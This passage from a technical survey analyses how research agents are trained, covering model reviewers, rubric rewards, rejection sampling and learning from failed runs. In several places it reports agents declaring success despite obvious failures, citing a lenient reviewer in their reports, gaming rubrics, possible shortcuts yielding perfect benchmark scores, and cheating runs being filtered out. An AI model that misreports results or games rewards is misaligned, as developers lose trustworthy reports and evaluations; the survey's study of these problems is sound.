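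Each experiment's record has a status, accepted or flagged, and a link to any earlier experiment whose model it continued. The system never deletes a record, so a developer who discovers a hack months later can find every model that descends from it. Du and colleagues report a hacking rate of 0.0%, meaning that no experiment submission contained a hack of the kinds they defined and could detect.

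### Research without a score

When an agent writes a paper on a question of its own, its judgement of the result is a poor substitute for a score. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce machine learning papers with little human help. Three failed, and the agents repeatedly declared success despite obvious failures.

Experts can provide better labels, but at a high cost. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and separate GPU credits. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer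 objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after a few it tested had failed. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

The researchers who rejected the papers knew that an agent had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But model reviewers raised many of the same objections. The agents had completed almost all of the engineering, so the rejections do not reflect broken code, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs. The agents gave up their more ambitious claims when the evidence went against them, but this evidence often came from small datasets and weak tests, so an abandoned hypothesis in these logs may be a good idea that was never properly tested.

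Ordinary peer review is cheaper but much noisier. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

### How accurate are model reviewers?

A model can review thousands of papers, but its judgement is hard to check, as the rejected NeurIPS experiments show. The agents' own reviewer, a model that saw only the finished paper, did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this does not show the reviewer was accurate, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record. A more lenient external tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this as important context in their final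 reports. If an agent can choose among several labels, a developer should not expect it to choose the most accurate one.

Past conference decisions provide a larger test. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer combines five model reviews into one decision. Sakana AI reports that it has a balanced accuracy of 69%, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected ones. Guessing would score 50%, and Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* gives 66% for agreement between human reviewers in a comparable study. The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation* reports that the automated reviewer also reached 66% on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training.

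A model that correctly judges 69% of good papers and 69% of bad ones may be as good as a human reviewer, but its verdicts are still weak labels for training. If 10% of an agent's papers are good, only about 20% of the papers the model accepts will be good. Asking the same model again helps less than running a second experiment, because the model is likely to repeat its mistakes.

Newer models also have difficulty telling the best papers from other good ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 as reviewers of 300 submissions to another leading conference, ICLR 2026. All three gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones. None of the models' ratings distinguished papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters, although the human ratings did. A model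 trained on such ratings could learn to avoid bad papers but would learn little about how to turn an acceptable paper into an excellent one.

The printed test statistics allow a rough estimate of how well each reviewer separates accepted from rejected papers. They fit a comparison of 100 accepted papers with 50 rejected ones, not the 200 and 100 that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez report. If the smaller numbers are right, a random accepted paper outscores a random rejected one 79% of the time for GPT-5.4, 75% for Claude and 69% for Gemini, counting ties as half. The human figure is 92%, but the comparison is unfair to the models because the conference used the human ratings to make its decisions. Gemini also gave higher ratings than the other two models. Its median for rejected papers was 6, the same as their median for accepted papers, so a fixed pass mark would be stricter with some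 reviewers than with others.

Other evaluations are less favourable. *PRISM* (2026) compares properties of the written reviews, such as how well they prioritise a paper's problems. For five automated reviewers, these properties almost never differed between accepted and rejected papers. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), model reviews correlate only weakly with human judgements, and undocumented details of the set-up can change the measured accuracy.

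Most of these tests use papers written by people, whereas a research agent needs labels for its own papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) finds that model reviewers give higher scores to papers written by models. Human checkers looked at 15 pairs with especially large differences in score and preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the model-written one in 33.3%. Selecting such extreme pairs probably exaggerates the model reviewers' error. Authors can also try to manipulate model reviewers, and *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that the organisers of a conference for AI-written papers caught this in two submissions.

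Even a reviewer that predicts conference decisions may fail to predict whether a method works. In MLRC-Bench, Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 rate agents' solutions on five qualities, including validity, rigour and innovativeness, and compared the ratings with measured performance. Innovativeness had a correlation of −0.06 with measured effectiveness, and the other correlations were also weak. The agents' solutions often performed worse than the baseline but still received favourable ratings.

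A novel method can fail, so a low correlation for innovativeness alone would not discredit the judge. The models in the study are also old, and the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human solution, so there was little success for o1 to recognise. But a developer who used these ratings as rewards would have had no reason to expect better programs.

### Rubrics for research plans

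A rubric divides a broad judgement into specific questions. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train models to write research plans. Other language models extracted a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan from each of several thousand published papers. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model then wrote plans, and a frozen copy of it graded them. The grader had the requirements and a reference solution, which made grading easier than writing.

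For each requirement, the grader checked whether the plan violated any of seven general guidelines, for example by being vague or having overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of requirements without a violation, minus a penalty if the plan exceeded 750 words. Without a length limit, the model wrote longer and longer plans, since a longer plan is more likely to mention something that satisfies a requirement.

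Goel and colleagues then had 25 machine learning experts spend 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. However, they found the trained model's plan clearer to carry out in only 44% of comparisons and more feasible in 36%. Nobody carried out the plans, so it is unknown whether they would have led to better research.

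Goel and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning of a smaller model on the reference solutions. The share of requirements satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, whereas RL with a grader of the same size raised it to 21.7%. The fine-tuned model copied the style of the solutions but ignored explicit requirements.

Models can also game rubrics. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11.9% to 34.1% of the criteria in earlier datasets could be inferred from the question alone, so a model could earn part of its reward by paraphrasing the question. *PaperGym* reduced this share to 3.7% by basing its questions on each paper's goal and background, and its reference answers on the paper's methods and experimental design.

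With these rubrics, Wang and colleagues improved three small Qwen models by about five points on average across five benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the training criteria and also graded all the benchmark answers, so part of the gain may reflect that model's biases. Wang and colleagues also had four models grade the same answers five times each and found the grades highly consistent. This rules out much random noise but not bias, because a judge that always gives longer plans higher scores would also be consistent.

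In both projects the model being trained generates its own plans, but the labels contain knowledge from published papers and from the other models that turned those papers into criteria. An improvement therefore does not show that a model can learn to plan research without outside help.

### When a weak label is good enough

Goel and colleagues argue that a grader can be imperfect as long as it tends to score better plans higher. Their data support this. A jury of three frontier models agreed only modestly with the experts on individual comparisons (Cohen's kappa of 0.297). The grader used in training was weaker than these models, yet training with it still produced plans that experts preferred.

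The example of the 1,000 edits shows how this can happen. Suppose edits to the data help 20% of the time and edits to the network help 5% of the time. With the same test as before, 20% of the data edits and 12.5% of the network edits will pass. The noise halves the difference from 15 percentage points to 7.5, but the data edits still have the higher pass rate. Comparing one edit of each kind would show almost nothing, but with 1,000 of each, the difference is more than four times its standard error. Perfect labels would give the same certainty with about a fifth of the data. Research agents can make many attempts that each take little compute, so accepting noisy labels is sometimes a better use of compute than repeating every run.

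This works only if the test errs equally often for both kinds of edit. Suppose network edits tend to overfit the validation data, so that 20% of the useless ones pass instead of 10%. Then 22% of network edits pass, and they wrongly appear better than data edits. More data would make the developer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

RL can amplify a grader's small bias because it reinforces whatever the grader rewards. In Goel and colleagues' main experiment, the grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model not used in training. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have misled the weaker grader. The grader also rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude rated them as less efficient, and the experts later had similar complaints about feasibility.

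Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, before the two graders diverged. A developer with access to a stronger model can do the same. Developers of frontier models have no stronger model to consult, and Goel and colleagues conclude that human experts would have to do this checking throughout development. Their single comparison of two models already took 225 hours.

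## Selecting successful runs for imitation

The simplest way to use an outcome label is rejection sampling, in which the label decides which runs a model should imitate. This puts a switch in front of each run in the training objective:

−Σᵢ kᵢ Σₜ log π(hᵢₜ, aᵢₜ | everything before step t of run i)

Here kᵢ is 1 if run i passed and 0 if it failed, and the rest is the fine-tuning loss from the first section. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe, in which the model being trained generates the runs itself. Developers of research agents more often take the runs from a stronger model, so most of the results below concern distillation.

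### What a kept run costs

If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, each kept run costs c/p. Suppose that an attempt at the leaf task uses 10 GPU-hours:

| | 50% success | 2% success |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per kept run | 2 | 50 |
| GPU-hours per kept run | 20 | 500 |
| GPU-hours for 1,000 kept runs | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success | 5 | 149 |

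If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, fifty attempts have a 36% chance of producing nothing to train on. Lucky successes also make up a larger share of the kept data than they would at a higher success rate.

Most published projects kept a large enough share of their attempts to make each kept run fairly cheap. *SWE-smith* (2025) had AI models repair bugs in existing software and kept 6,457 of 17,906 attempts, or 36%. In a separate test, the success rate fell from 58.6% on easy tasks to 17.0% on hard ones, so each kept run took about six attempts on hard tasks and fewer than two on easy ones. *Terminal-World* (2026) made one attempt at each of 5,723 command-line tasks, and about 2,300 succeeded. Each attempt cost 7 cents in model fees, so each success cost about 18 cents. Together AI's *DSGym* (2026) kept 2,000 of 3,700 data science examples, but a language model judged their quality.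 A 2% success rate is so expensive in machine learning research because every attempt involves training a large model, which none of these projects had to do.

### Why easy tasks take over

Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks 100 times, with a success rate of 50% on half of the tasks and 2% on the other half. If the developer keeps only the successful runs, about 2,500 come from the easier tasks and 100 from the harder ones, so the easier tasks supply about 96% of the training data. When every task gets the same number of attempts, each task's share of the data is proportional to its success rate, and tasks the agent never solves are missing from the data.

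*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that a widely used collection of model-written solutions to mathematics problems contained relatively few solutions to the hardest problems. These problems were the largest group in the original set, but they accounted for only 10.5% of the solutions, and 51.1% of the hardest problems had no solution in the collection.

Capping the number of runs kept per task reduces the imbalance. With a cap of three, the developer in the invented example keeps 150 runs from the easier tasks and about 89 from the harder ones. If the developer also stops after the third success, an easier task needs only about six attempts instead of 100, which frees some 4,700 attempts for the harder tasks. Tong and colleagues sampled until every problem had the same number of correct solutions, or until harder problems had more, with a limit on the total attempts. Both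 methods beat ordinary rejection sampling with the same amount of training data. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly gives problems 2, 10 or 100 attempts depending on their difficulty.

This takes less compute in mathematics. Tong and colleagues could generate about 35,000 solutions in one GPU-hour, whereas a single attempt at the leaf task takes ten GPU-hours.

The evidence for agents is less clear. *SWE-smith* reports that training on many successful runs of the same task made the student worse, so it caps each task at three runs, which leaves 5,016 runs in total. *SWE-Master* (2026) excluded tasks on which all attempts had the same outcome, and its student solved 57.8% of test problems, compared with 54.2% without this filter. But *SWE-smith* found no trend when it compared four training sets of increasing difficulty: the students solved 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%. With 500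 test problems, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit from harder tasks. Perhaps the harm comes from training on many near-copies of one solution rather than from the tasks being easy.

### ML-AutoResearch

The *ML-AutoResearch* project applied this method to machine learning experiments. Cai and Behl (2026) described an early version in *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, and Cai and colleagues described the current one.

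GPT-5 first listed 1,000 research topics. For each, it proposed a task and, where needed, a public dataset. It then wrote starter code and a program to evaluate submissions. An agent based on GPT-5 tried every task. If something broke, the system either gave GPT-5 the error messages so it could fix the code or had it write the code again, and it discarded tasks that still failed after a set number of tries. This left 555 working tasks, and no human had to write or check any of them.

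Cai and colleagues kept 17,000 of GPT-5's roughly 34,000 trajectories on these tasks, but the share of all attempts kept was probably well below 50%. In the early version, the 34,000 are the runs left after a first filter removed those without a valid submission and those longer than 48,000 tokens. If GPT-5 used its full allowance of 256 attempts per task, about 142,000 in total, only 12% ended up in the training set.

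Keeping only runs that beat the baseline excludes all 195 tasks on which GPT-5 never did so. GPT-5 almost always succeeded on another 175 tasks and had mixed results on 185. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, about two thirds of the successful runs would come from the 175 on which it almost always succeeded.

### Results on MLGym and MLAgentBench

The main test was MLGym, a set of 13 tasks from Nathani, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *MLGym*. An agent receives a working program and has to improve its score. The tasks range from image classification to simple games, so their scores have no common scale. MLGym combines them into a measure called AUP, the area under the performance profile. For scores where higher is better, *LLM-First Search* (2025) writes the profile as

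ρ(τ) = share of tasks with log₁₀(best score of any model / this model's score) ≤ τ

and AUP is the area under this curve, up to the point where the curves of all the models have stopped rising. A model therefore gets a high AUP by staying close to the best model on many tasks. Its AUP also depends on the other models in the comparison, since one very poor model extends the range and adds area for everyone else. Invalid runs need a special rule. *MLE-Dojo* (2025), which borrows the measure, bases their ratio on the lowest valid score of any model.

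| Student | Gain in AUP on MLGym | Valid runs on MLGym, before and after training | Score on MLAgentBench, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7% | 17 and 30 of 36 (without the 3-SAT task) | 0.000 and 0.101 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 21 and 38 of 39 | 0.044 and 0.215 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.9% | 29 and 38 of 39 | 0.126 and 0.420 |

These results are averages over three evaluation seeds. When Cai and colleagues trained the 8B and 14B students three times each, AUP rose from 0.871 to 0.910 (4.4%) for the 8B student and from 0.904 to 0.940 (4.0%) for the 14B student. The spread between training runs was about as large as these gains, at 0.040 for the 8B student and 0.035 for the 14B student. The early version had reported gains of 9% at 4B and 12% at 8B.

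More data may help. When Cai and colleagues added runs by GPT-5.4, the best run of the 14B student was 7.0% above the untrained model, compared with 1.8% with the original data alone. This comparison used only one seed.

The gains are larger on MLAgentBench, a second benchmark with different code and evaluators. The 14B student beat the untrained model on all three seeds, scoring 0.207, 0.469 and 0.584 against 0.124, 0.000 and 0.254. The 8B student was ahead on two seeds, and both models scored zero on the third. With only five tasks, a single success can change the average a lot.

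Some of the MLGym scores are implausibly high. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the trained 8B and 14B models each had two valid runs out of three and an average accuracy of 0.667, counting the invalid run as zero, so every valid run must have scored 100%. Even the best published classifiers make some mistakes on CIFAR-10, so either the agents had access to the test labels or the evaluation was faulty. On image captioning, the trained 14B model's average of 0.760 and the spread of its scores are consistent with one ordinary score of 0.28 and two perfect scores, which would mean that the agent reproduced the reference captions word for word in those two runs. If GPT-5's own runs contained such shortcuts, a filter for high scores would have selected them.

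Cai and colleagues checked whether the training tasks resembled the test tasks. They found no shared sequences of eight words, and only six training tasks had a similarity above 0.6 to any test task. But they compared task names and descriptions, not datasets. The prompt for generating tasks gives CIFAR-10 as an example, so a student may have seen a test task's dataset in training without having seen the task itself.

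### An open-weight teacher

Does the recipe need a teacher as strong as GPT-5? Cai and colleagues had Qwen3-32B attempt the same 555 tasks. It produced about 6,000 trajectories, of which 2,100 passed the filters. Students trained on these gained 3.0% at 8B and 3.2% at 14B:

| Evaluation seed | 8B before | 8B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.576 | 1.746 | 1.713 | 1.740 |
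| 123 | 0.633 | 0.552 | 0.622 | 0.635 |
| 456 | 0.852 | 0.853 | 0.912 | 0.976 |

AUP varies far more between seeds than between models, and all four models' scores rise and fall together from seed to seed, so models should be compared on the same seed. The 8B student gained 0.171 on one seed, lost 0.081 on another and stayed level on the third. Its average gain of 0.030 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the experiment does not show that training helped. The 14B student improved on all three seeds, by 0.035 on average with a standard error of 0.015. This result is more encouraging, but three seeds are too few to rule out chance.

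Even a clear gain would have come from distillation, because the teacher was more than twice as large as either student and GPT-5 designed and checked the tasks.

### Which runs to keep

Cai and colleagues compared training on all runs with training on runs selected by either of two filters. The baseline filter keeps runs that beat the baseline. The z-score filter drops runs whose z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the task's average score, is under a threshold. The baseline filter gave a better result than no filter on 9 of the 13 MLGym tasks. It also beat the z-score filter on 9 tasks and tied with it on one. Each task and setting has only one result, and some margins are tiny, such as 2.632 against 2.628 on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

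They also tried z-score thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and found that 0.1 worked best. They call it the strictest of the three, but under their own rule it is the loosest, because a run has to be only slightly above average to stay. The training settings suggest a possible explanation. They include a "drop" threshold with a default of 1.0, which could mean that the program drops runs more than that many standard deviations *below* the average. In that case 0.1 would indeed be the strictest. If scores follow a normal distribution, the two readings give very different datasets:

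| Threshold | Runs kept if the cut is above the average | Runs kept if the cut is below the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 84% |

A developer who wants to copy the setting has to find out which reading is correct. The choice of threshold also affects the main comparison, which used the z-score filter at 1.0. At 0.1, the z-score filter beats the baseline filter on 7 of the 13 tasks and ties on two. This weakens Cai and colleagues' conclusion that the baseline filter is best, although the results at 0.1 again include perfect scores on CIFAR-10.

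Evidence from software engineering supports filtering in general. *Dockerless* (2026) used a verifier to rank 16,000 runs by coding agents without executing the code. Training on all 16,000 did not improve on the base model on any of three benchmarks. Training on the 4,000 top-ranked runs gave higher scores than training on 4,000 random ones on all three benchmarks, by 2.4 to 3.4 points.

Runs can also be filtered by how the agent worked. For *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected runs in which frontier models trained smaller language models. They removed runs in which the agent cheated, made no measurable improvement, or showed bad habits, such as trying one training recipe after another without looking at any of the smaller model's mistakes. Training on the remaining runs, only 324 in total, raised the open-weight model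 Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 13.1 to 30.0 on PostTrainBench. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 in the same set-up.

This is a much larger gain than *ML-AutoResearch* achieved with 17,000 runs. The two projects used different students, teachers and tasks, so we can't attribute the difference to the filter. Evidently, a few hundred carefully chosen sessions can change a capable student's behaviour. During collection, Gao, Yu and colleagues also gave the teachers extra guidance against the bad habits, so the runs were better before any filtering. The student did not get that guidance in the test.

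### The bias towards short runs

About 35% of the runs in *ML-AutoResearch* exceeded the training limit of 32,768 tokens. Cai and colleagues found that, with the 4B student, dropping these runs worked better than cutting them short, even though it left less data. A run that is cut short may show an agent's changes without their results.

However, the longest third of the runs is likely to include more hard tasks, slow repairs and repeated experiments than a random third would. Suppose that 60 of 100 successful runs go straight to a solution and 40 first recover from a dead end. If the length limit excludes 30 of those 40 and none of the others, the share of runs that include a recovery falls from 40% to 14%.

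It is unclear how much this matters for the students' scores. The limit differs between the main text and the list of training settings, where it is about 65,000 tokens. In a direct comparison of the two lengths, each did better on three MLGym tasks, and the results on the other seven were identical. The problem is worse for longer experiments, and either limit would exclude most of the experiment agent's work in *SciDER*. Gao, Yu and colleagues avoided both cutting and dropping runs by splitting each session at the points where Codex condensed its history because its context was full. This gave 1,240 training examples from 324 sessions.

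Other developers favour short runs on purpose. *SlimSearcher* (2026) trains web-search agents. It samples four runs per question, excludes questions where all four succeed or all four fail, and keeps the correct run that uses the fewest tool calls and tokens for each remaining question. This is reasonable for looking up a fact. In research, the same rule would tend to discard runs in which the agent repeats an experiment with a second seed, because the repeat uses more tool calls and tokens and usually leaves the answer unchanged.

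### Research skill or competent tool use?

Before training, the students in *ML-AutoResearch* failed mostly because they got stuck in editing loops, making one ineffective change after another until they ran out of rounds. After training, they escaped these loops, and their most common failure was submitting in the wrong format. Frontier models more often failed with a valid result below the baseline. Cai and colleagues interpret this as a lack of creativity that their students overcome, but the shares of each failure type cannot show that, because a model that often fails on format has fewer chances to fail on quality.

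The increase in valid runs suggests that the students mainly learned to use their tools. One way to test this is to look only at tasks where a model had three valid runs both before and after training. The 14B model had eight such tasks, and its average improved on five and got worse on three. The 8B model had six, and its average improved on five, including image captioning, where the spread again suggests a perfect score.

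On the house price task, the 4B student and the 8B student that learned from Qwen3-32B both scored exactly 0.880 in all three runs. The untrained 8B model averaged 0.899. The two students probably submitted the starter program unchanged, which counts as a valid run but involves no research.

Some evidence also suggests that the students gained real skill. They improved on MLAgentBench, so they learned more than MLGym's submission format, although the untrained models scored so close to zero there that basic competence could again explain much of the difference. In a test called AutoResearch, the agent had to improve the training script of a small language model. The trained students proposed better settings on their first attempt and improved the model's score by 5%. Choosing good settings is a useful but modest part of research. Nathani and colleagues found that the frontier models of early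 2025 also improved on baselines mostly by finding better settings, without new algorithms or hypotheses.

### What a success filter removes

The filter keeps null results from runs that later succeed, like the leaf run, but discards any run in which no experiment brings an improvement. According to the survey *Terminal Agents* (2026), filtering for success can remove the interactions from which a model would learn diagnosis and adaptation. The discarded runs also include systematic errors. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found that on some mathematics problems a model repeatedly arrives at the same wrong solution.

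*Terminal-World* compared training on successful runs alone with training on a mix of successes and failures. An 8B student trained only on the 2,300 successful runs solved 10.1% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, while one trained on a subset of the same size that included failures solved 12.4%. At 14B, the figures were 15.7% and 18.0%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so each difference is two tasks and could be due to chance.

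If the effect is real, it need not contradict *Dockerless*. With a single attempt per task, removing the failures also removes about 60% of the tasks, including the harder ones. With many attempts per task, a filter can drop most failures and still keep an example of nearly every task the agent can solve. It also matters which model produced the runs. The teacher in *Terminal-World* solved 38.2% of the benchmark, compared with 2.2% for the untrained 8B student, so even the teacher's failures contained much that the student could not yet do. A model has less to gain from copying its own failures whole, though parts of them may still be useful.

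Filtering also removes the evidence of when to stop. Suppose that 1,000 runs have made no progress after ten experiments, and that 50 of them succeed if the agent continues. The filter keeps those 50 and discards the other 950. Continuing led to success in 5% of these runs in the original logs, but in all of those in the training data. It contains no example in which giving up was the right decision, so a student has no way to learn what a hopeless run looks like.

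Successful runs may also teach little about escaping a loop, since they rarely contain a long one. More than 25% of the runs by the 32B student in *SWE-smith* included a series of at least ten repeated commands, compared with less than 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its main teacher. Runs with such a series failed 89% of the time.

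## Extracting training signal from dead ends

Many of the steps that a success filter discards are sound. An agent whose experiment brings no improvement may still have loaded the data correctly, repaired an error on the way and measured the result properly. Developers have tried at least six ways to learn from such attempts. In rough order of how much of the failure they use, these are:

| Method | What it takes from a failure | Evidence from | Who made the attempts |
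|---|---|---|---|
| Keep inherited steps | Crashes and repairs on the way to a success | Machine learning competitions | Almost entirely a teacher |
| Mask mistakes | The sound steps of a failed run | Software repair | A teacher |
| Relabel the goal | The whole run, with a new goal | Websites and online tools | Another model, later the student |
| Train on the whole search | Every wrong turn and return | A number puzzle | Search programs |
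| Contrast failure with success | The difference between them | Mathematics and software | A teacher or the model itself |
| Predict the result | The change and its measured effect | Machine learning experiments | Several models and human researchers |

None of the published work described here tests the middle four methods on machine learning experiments. These methods come from tasks in which an attempt is usually either right or wrong, so failures are easier to recognise than in research.

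### Keeping the steps that a success inherited

*Frontis-MA1* builds part of its fine-tuning data from tree searches that the open-weight model GLM-4.7 ran on machine learning tasks. It cuts each tree into segments. Each segment starts with a draft, improve or crossover step and includes the debug steps that directly follow it on the same branch, so it contains one idea and the attempts to make it work.

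The last program of a segment must reach at least bronze medal level. If the segment began with an improve step, the program must also beat its parent, and after a crossover it must beat the better of its two parents. The developers keep a one-step segment if it passes these tests. For longer segments, a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the task, the code changes, the results and the final program. It keeps a step only if the final program inherits the step's strategy or its repair.

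Suppose an agent continues the leaf run from program 5, which scored 0.902 (the steps are invented):

| Step | Operator | Change | Result | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | improve | Averages the predictions of two different networks | Out-of-memory error | Yes, the final program still averages them |
| b | debug | Trains both networks for half as long | Out-of-memory error | No, this does nothing about memory |
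| c | debug | Trains one network at a time and saves its predictions | Crash, the two prediction files do not match | Yes, the final program still does this |
| d | debug | Matches the predictions by photograph name | 0.911 | Yes, this makes the program work |

If step d had scored 0.899, the developers would have discarded all four steps, even though the repairs in c and d would have been just as good. Branches that never recover contribute nothing. The rule would probably keep only step 5 of the original leaf run, because programs 1 and 3 appear to fall short of a medal and step 4 did not beat its parent.

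The rule also keeps step a, whose code ran out of memory. The instructions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro require keeping a faulty program when later steps repair it and preserve its idea. The student therefore learns to write both the faulty program and the repairs.

The finished dataset has 26,259 examples, of which 74.0% are drafts, 16.5% debug steps, 6.6% improvements and 2.8% crossovers. Most of the drafts have nothing to do with failed branches, because the developers sampled 17,245 of them as separate complete solutions, with at most four per task. The remaining 9,014 examples come from search trees, and 48% of those are debug steps, while 19% are improvements. The search-tree examples thus largely train the student to repair programs.

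GLM-4.7 wrote nearly all the examples, so training on them is distillation. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 651 of them, and the developers later trained that model as a smaller companion to *Frontis-MA1*, so 2.5% of the companion's data are self-generated. Both models also went through RL, so their benchmark results do not show how much the inheritance rule contributed.

### Why null results are harder to use than crashes

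*Frontis-MA1*'s rule turns many crashes into training examples, but no null results. After a crash, a repair has worked if the next version runs. A null result has at least three possible explanations: the idea is bad, the code implements it incorrectly, or the idea helps but noise hid the gain.

At step 4 of the leaf run, new class weights changed the score from 0.889 to 0.888. The difference between two such scores has an error of about 0.007, so even if the weights truly add 0.005, the score would still drop this much or more about one time in five. To reduce the error to 0.0025, half of that gain, the agent would need about eight independent runs of each program. Interpreting this single null result would therefore take 26 GPU-hours at 1.6 GPU-hours per run, more than the agent's whole allowance of 24 hours on one GPU.

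Faulty code seems to be a less common cause of dead ends when the idea is simple. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 implement the same ideas on three tasks from MLE-bench. For 58 of 66 ideas, the two versions' effects were within 0.25σ of each other, where σ is the standard deviation of the score changes on a task. For 25 ideas, the two versions scored exactly the same. The exceptions were mostly vague ideas that left choices open, or runs in which a model set its own time limit and then submitted a trivial prediction.

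Small effects remain a problem, though. Bansal and colleagues warn that the sign of a change smaller than 0.25σ may depend on how the data happened to be split, and many of their ideas fall in this range. More complicated ideas also leave more room for implementation errors. For example, Gao and colleagues' agent left out the module it was supposed to test on the optic disc. If a developer blames the idea for a null result caused by such an error, the student may learn to avoid something that works.

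### Keeping the sound steps of a failed run

Rejection sampling puts a switch in front of each run. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, put one in front of each step instead:

−Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢₜ log π(hᵢₜ, aᵢₜ | everything before step t of run i)

A critic model flags harmful steps in each failed run. The weight wᵢₜ is 0 for flagged steps and 1 for all others, including every step of a successful run. Flagged steps stay in the context, so the student learns how to continue after a mistake without learning to make it. If the critic flagged step 4 of the leaf run, the score of 0.888 would remain in the context, and the student would learn to return to program 3.

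The method makes sense only if failed runs are mostly sound. From a hand count in 20 trajectories of software repair, Slinko and colleagues estimate that at most 24% of the steps in unresolved runs are mistakes. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on runs from the *SWE-smith* collection, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the critic, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems:

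| Training data | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in seven attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | – |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Both, nothing masked | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Both, failed runs masked | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Both, all runs masked | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Training on the failed runs alone raised the score from 7.0% to 28.5%, almost as much as training on the successful ones. Both sets evidently contained most of what this student needed to learn from its teacher, such as how to search a codebase and run the tests.

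Masking matters much less. Adding masked failures to the successful runs raised performance by 1.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). But two models trained on the same data with different seeds differ by 1.1 points on average, so the gain could be partly due to a lucky seed. Slinko and colleagues also trained five models on failed runs alone, two with masking and three without. Both masked models beat all three unmasked ones, which would happen by chance one time in ten. Adding masked failures to the successful runs did not raise the share of problems solved at least once in seven attempts, so the failures may have made the student more reliable without extending what it can solve.

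The critic is also inaccurate. On 444 human-labelled steps, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. Most mistakes therefore stayed in the training data. When the critic also masked steps in successful runs, the score fell by 2.8 points, perhaps because this removed steps that looked wrong but were necessary.

Such labels may be even less reliable for longer tasks. *FailForge* (2026) points out that individual bad steps are hard to identify in large software projects because feedback is sparse and early actions affect much later ones. Slinko and colleagues tell the critic to imagine the shortest correct solution and compare every step with it, which can also be unfair to reasonable steps in research. Step 4 of the leaf run turned out to be a dead end, but testing the class weights was reasonable. A critic that marks such steps as harmful trains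 the student to avoid experiments whose results are uncertain.

How much a student model learns from failures also depends on its size. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) trained students on 2,500 failed command-line runs by DeepSeek-V3.2. The 32B student solved 16.1% of the test tasks, slightly more than one trained on 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6 (15.4%). The 8B student solved only 3.5%, compared with 5.6% when trained on the Claude runs. Successful DeepSeek runs worked better than either for both students, but there were three times as many of them as failed ones.

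### Giving a failed run a different goal

A run that misses its goal may have achieved something else. In hindsight relabelling, the developer keeps the run as it is and replaces the goal with one that the run did achieve. The idea comes from robotics-style RL, where an arm that pushes an object to the wrong place has still shown how to push it to that place. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies it to language model agents. In one of its examples, an agent compares seven suppliers and finds that the best offer is just above the user's price limit. The purchase fails, but the comparison is complete and correct.

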